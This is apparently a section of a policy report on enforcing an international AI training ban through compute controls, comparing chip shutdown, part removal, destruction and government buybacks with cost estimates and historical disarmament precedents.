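| Removal of key parts | Days to months | Lost rent, plus storage | All, or only those that need several linked servers | Every chip, once its owner has the parts |
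| Purchase by the state | None, since the chips still work | $15,000 to $26,000 per H100-equivalent, paid once | None, if the government keeps them running | Every chip, in the government's hands |
| Destruction | As long as it takes to make new chips | The purchase price, if owners receive compensation | All, permanently | Undeclared chips and new production |

### Switching chips off and removing parts

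When inspectors can't verify how a chip is being used, the MIRI draft requires it to stay off. Checking that a chip stays off is easier than checking what a running chip is doing. It also reveals nothing about the owner's data, so it would suit military sites.

But a meter on the whole building would not be enough. In a year, 32 H100s could be used to break the draft's training ban, and they draw only about 22 kilowatts, which could be mistaken for lighting and ventilation in a site built for 10,000. Inspectors would have to disconnect and seal the power supply to each rack.

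Switching chips off costs little to carry out but is expensive for owners. At the mid-October transaction price reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an idle H100 loses about $24,000 in rent a year. Switching off all 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that were running at the end of 2025 would cost $290 billion to $380 billion a year. The true loss would be smaller, because idle chips use no electricity and a training ban would lower rents. Still, if a halt lasts for decades, buying a chip once would cost far less than compensating its owner every year. Switching chips off also preserves the stock, because unpowered chips barely age.

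Inspectors could slow down a restart by removing parts. Taking out an accelerator's memory would probably ruin the chip, but they could store the GPUs away from their servers or remove the fast network equipment between servers. Without that equipment, each server could still run existing models but would take years to break the training ban on its own. The delay would last only until the owner found replacement parts, and other computers use much of the same network equipment.

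### Who has proposed shutting down or destroying chips

Most public calls for a shutdown focus on large clusters. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack data centers. Those attacks would target particular projects and leave most of the world's chips intact.

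Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and shutting down the factories that make them. They estimate that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, which would give other countries time to intervene. They decided against it because they expect monitoring to work and don't think the extra time is clearly worth the loss of every AI service. Letting members keep their chips also gives countries a reason to join.

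That reasoning holds only if inspectors can monitor the chips. The earlier draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls gathering chips in monitored sites the only feasible option "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles," and the November 2025 version keeps the phrase. If monitoring failed, destruction would be the obvious alternative to leaving chips switched off indefinitely.

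Destroying chips would gain little time if the factories stayed open. At their late-2025 rate, the five largest makers could replace the whole stock of 20 million H100-equivalents in a little over a year. About every minute, they shipped 32 H100-equivalents, enough to break the MIRI draft's ban by running for a year. The draft lets production continue under monitoring, although the United States and China could agree to cap production.

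Governments also can't destroy chips they haven't found. If they destroyed every declared chip and 1% of the stock stayed hidden, the owners of the hidden chips would have 200,000 H100-equivalents, and nobody else would have any. Owners who expected to lose their chips would also have more reason to hide them. Destruction is better protection against a government that seizes its own monitored data centers, because it leaves no chips to seize.

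Scher and colleagues mention a compromise in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Both could keep using their chips until one withdrew. But a government might hesitate to give a rival that power, and Nvidia's objection to kill switches would also apply.

### Broken chips and spare parts

The MIRI draft treats a broken, defective, surplus or retired chip as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. Owners may destroy chips only under supervision and by an approved method, and the result is recorded in a destruction certificate. They also need permission to salvage or resell parts. An annex would give the details, but it has not been written.

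The certificates stop owners from taking working chips off the register by reporting them broken. Without them, a few thousand false reports would be hard to spot among the genuine ones.

Honest reports of broken hardware are a problem too, because the hardware often contains parts that still work, such as a good GPU on a failed board. At an annual loss rate of 9%, a hidden group of 32 H100s would lose about three chips in a year. Salvage from a tiny fraction of the chips that lawful owners discard could replace them. A useful annex would therefore require inspectors to record each serial number before destruction and make sure that the processor and its memory are destroyed along with the board.

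The salvage rule would also make repairs harder for lawful data centers. If production stopped and owners depended on old machines for spares, a strict ban on salvage would gradually shut down permitted services. The technical body could avoid this by approving salvage inside monitored sites and keeping a record of each part.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site. They also want officials to watch the repair trade. The government's price would have to beat what repairers offer, which could rise quickly if chips became scarce. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that old A100 servers in China tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling.

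### What a buyback would cost

Accelerators have no single market price. HOBI, a company that handles retired equipment, reports $15,000 to $20,000 for used H100-class chips in *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*. *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of the online marketplace Stoa, lists an H100 at $25,860, which is within the range that Epoch AI estimates buyers paid for new ones in 2025. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, warns that most published prices for used chips are asking prices rather than sale prices.

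Chips do not always get cheaper as they age. B200s were selling for 158% of their launch price in September, according to data from the company Silicon Data cited in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (MPAK, 2026). H100s had kept more than half of their original price and A100s about a quarter.

The 2.6 million H100-equivalents without a listed owner are a reasonable guide to how much computing capacity is in clusters too small to monitor in place. By Epoch AI's estimates, 5.9 million H100-equivalents are held outside the five largest owners, but this is a loose upper limit because many of those chips are in big data centers and would not have to move. For example, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held about 44% of the world's capacity in September 2026.

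| Chips bought | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | At $15,000 to $20,000 (used) | At $26,000 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stock, end of 2025 | 20 million | $300–400 billion | $520 billion |
| Whole stock, if it reaches 50 million | 50 million | $750 billion–1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| All chips outside the five largest owners | 5.9 million | $89–118 billion | $153 billion |
| Chips without a listed owner | 2.6 million | $39–52 billion | $68 billion |
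| 1% of the stock, end of 2025 | 200,000 | $3–4 billion | $5 billion |

These totals assume that computing speed costs the same on every chip, which probably makes them too high. IntuitionLabs cites $30,000 to $50,000 for a new B200, or roughly $12,000 to $20,000 per H100-equivalent, and Google pays even less for its own TPUs. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chip prices leave out servers, networks and buildings. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a complete H100 server sells for 38% more than its eight GPUs. If governments also had to compensate owners for data centers left without chips, the bill would be much larger.

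Even so, buying the whole stock at the end of 2025 would cost about as much as buyers now spend on new hardware in a year. IntuitionLabs reports that Nvidia's data-center division took in $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026. At used prices, the stock would cost three to five times that amount.

A buyback on this scale would also tend to raise prices, because governments would compete with private buyers, some of whom want tens of thousands of used chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). A training ban could lower prices if many companies sold their chips at once. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* gives the example of used Teslas, which lost 25% to 30% of their value a year after Tesla cut its prices for new cars. The cost of a buyback could therefore depend heavily on whether the law based compensation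 on prices before or after the ban.

Buying back the chips in large data centers would cost a government hundreds of billions of dollars and add little control, since inspectors can monitor those chips where they are. A buyback makes more sense for small clusters, where the alternative is moving the chips and monitoring them for decades.

### How a guaranteed price affects declaration and hoarding

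A guaranteed price gives owners a reason to come forward, especially if they have no other legal way to sell. Suppose an owner cares only about money and would lose a hidden chip if inspectors found it. Declaring the chip pays if

G > (1 − q) · V − q · F

G is the guaranteed price, V is what the chip is worth if it stays hidden, q is the chance that inspectors find it and F is the fine.

The black-market price strongly affects whether owners would declare their chips. B300 servers cost up to $3.4 million in China, five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). If a government offered the US price for a chip worth 5.5 times as much hidden, declaring it would pay off only if the owner expected at least an 82% chance of being caught. A fine of ten times the US price would lower that threshold to 29%. The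 markup exists because of American export rules, so an agreement that changed those rules could shrink it.

A government or company that keeps chips to train a banned model would not sell them at any guaranteed price. A buyback can still help inspectors by buying chips from owners who only want money, which leaves fewer places to search and fewer chips for a cheater to buy.

A buyback on the wrong terms could increase the stock of chips. If governments promise to buy chips later, companies buying them today face less risk that they will lose value. Owners would also hold out if they expected a better offer. Governments could pay only for chips sold before the announcement, which they could check by serial number, and lower the price every month to discourage waiting. They would also have to control new production, or sellers could spend the money on newer chips that nobody monitors.

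### What earlier programs reached

| Program | Removed | Share of the stock | Basis for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 66 large warships in the opening plan | About 57% of the three largest navies' tonnage | Lists of named ships |
| Chemical weapons, 1997–2023 | 72,304 metric tons | 100% of declared stocks | Inspectors at destruction sites |
| Australian gun buyback, 1996–1997 | About 640,000 guns | About a fifth of all guns | Estimates of total ownership |
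| New Zealand gun buyback, 2019 | About 56,000 guns | A third to nearly all of the banned guns | Estimates, without a full register |
| Iranian seizures of mining machines | About 230,000 by 2024 | At most about 36% of unlicensed machines | Officials' statements |

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships and battlecruisers of five countries. It closely followed the American opening plan, under which the United States, Britain and Japan would scrap 66 ships that they had built or were building. The treaty named the ships each country could keep, and nobody could hide a battleship for long. Navies had six months to make the other ships unfit for war, which included removing their guns, and 18 months to finish scrapping them.

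That is a good model for chips, because removing parts worked quickly and destruction made the result permanent. Destruction also delayed rearmament after the treaty ended in 1936. Japan started building the battleship *Yamato* the following year and needed four years to finish it. Replacing destroyed chips would be much faster if the chip factories still existed.

In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last chemical weapons declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 26 years after the treaty took effect and 16 years after its original deadline. But inspectors could certify the destruction only of weapons that governments declared. Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons in 2013, yet UN investigators blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017. North Korea never joined the treaty, and South Korea estimates the North's stock at 2,500 to 5,000 metric tons. If that is right,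 the destroyed weapons were about 94% to 97% of the total including North Korea's. If the same share of the AI accelerators in existence at the end of 2025 were destroyed, about 700,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents would remain.

Gun buybacks reached many more owners, but their results are less certain. Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns after a gunman killed 35 people in 1996, and paid owners about A$300 million for their guns. Several states had never registered rifles and shotguns, so nobody knows what share of the banned guns owners handed in. Imports later brought the total number of guns back to its 1996 level, although many of the most dangerous types remained banned.

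New Zealand had the same problem after the Christchurch mosque attacks in 2019. Consultants estimated that owners had between 56,000 and 173,000 of the newly banned guns, so the buyback could have reached anywhere from a third to nearly all of them. The government paid up to 95% of list price for nearly new guns and 25% for those in poor condition. A chip buyback could similarly pay less for broken chips, and sales records would provide a starting count of chips, which neither country had for guns.

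Seizures of cryptocurrency mining machines are the closest hardware precedent. Police in the Malaysian state of Sarawak crushed 1,069 machines with a steamroller in 2021, but there was no count of how many others were running. Iranian officials said in 2024 that they had found about 230,000 unlicensed machines. In 2025, a power company official in Tehran estimated that 427,000 machines were running, over 95% of them without a license. These figures suggest that the searches had reached about 36% of the unlicensed machines.

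The true share may be lower, because Iran did not destroy everything it seized. In 2023 the agency storing about 150,000 of the machines said it would return many to their owners after court rulings.
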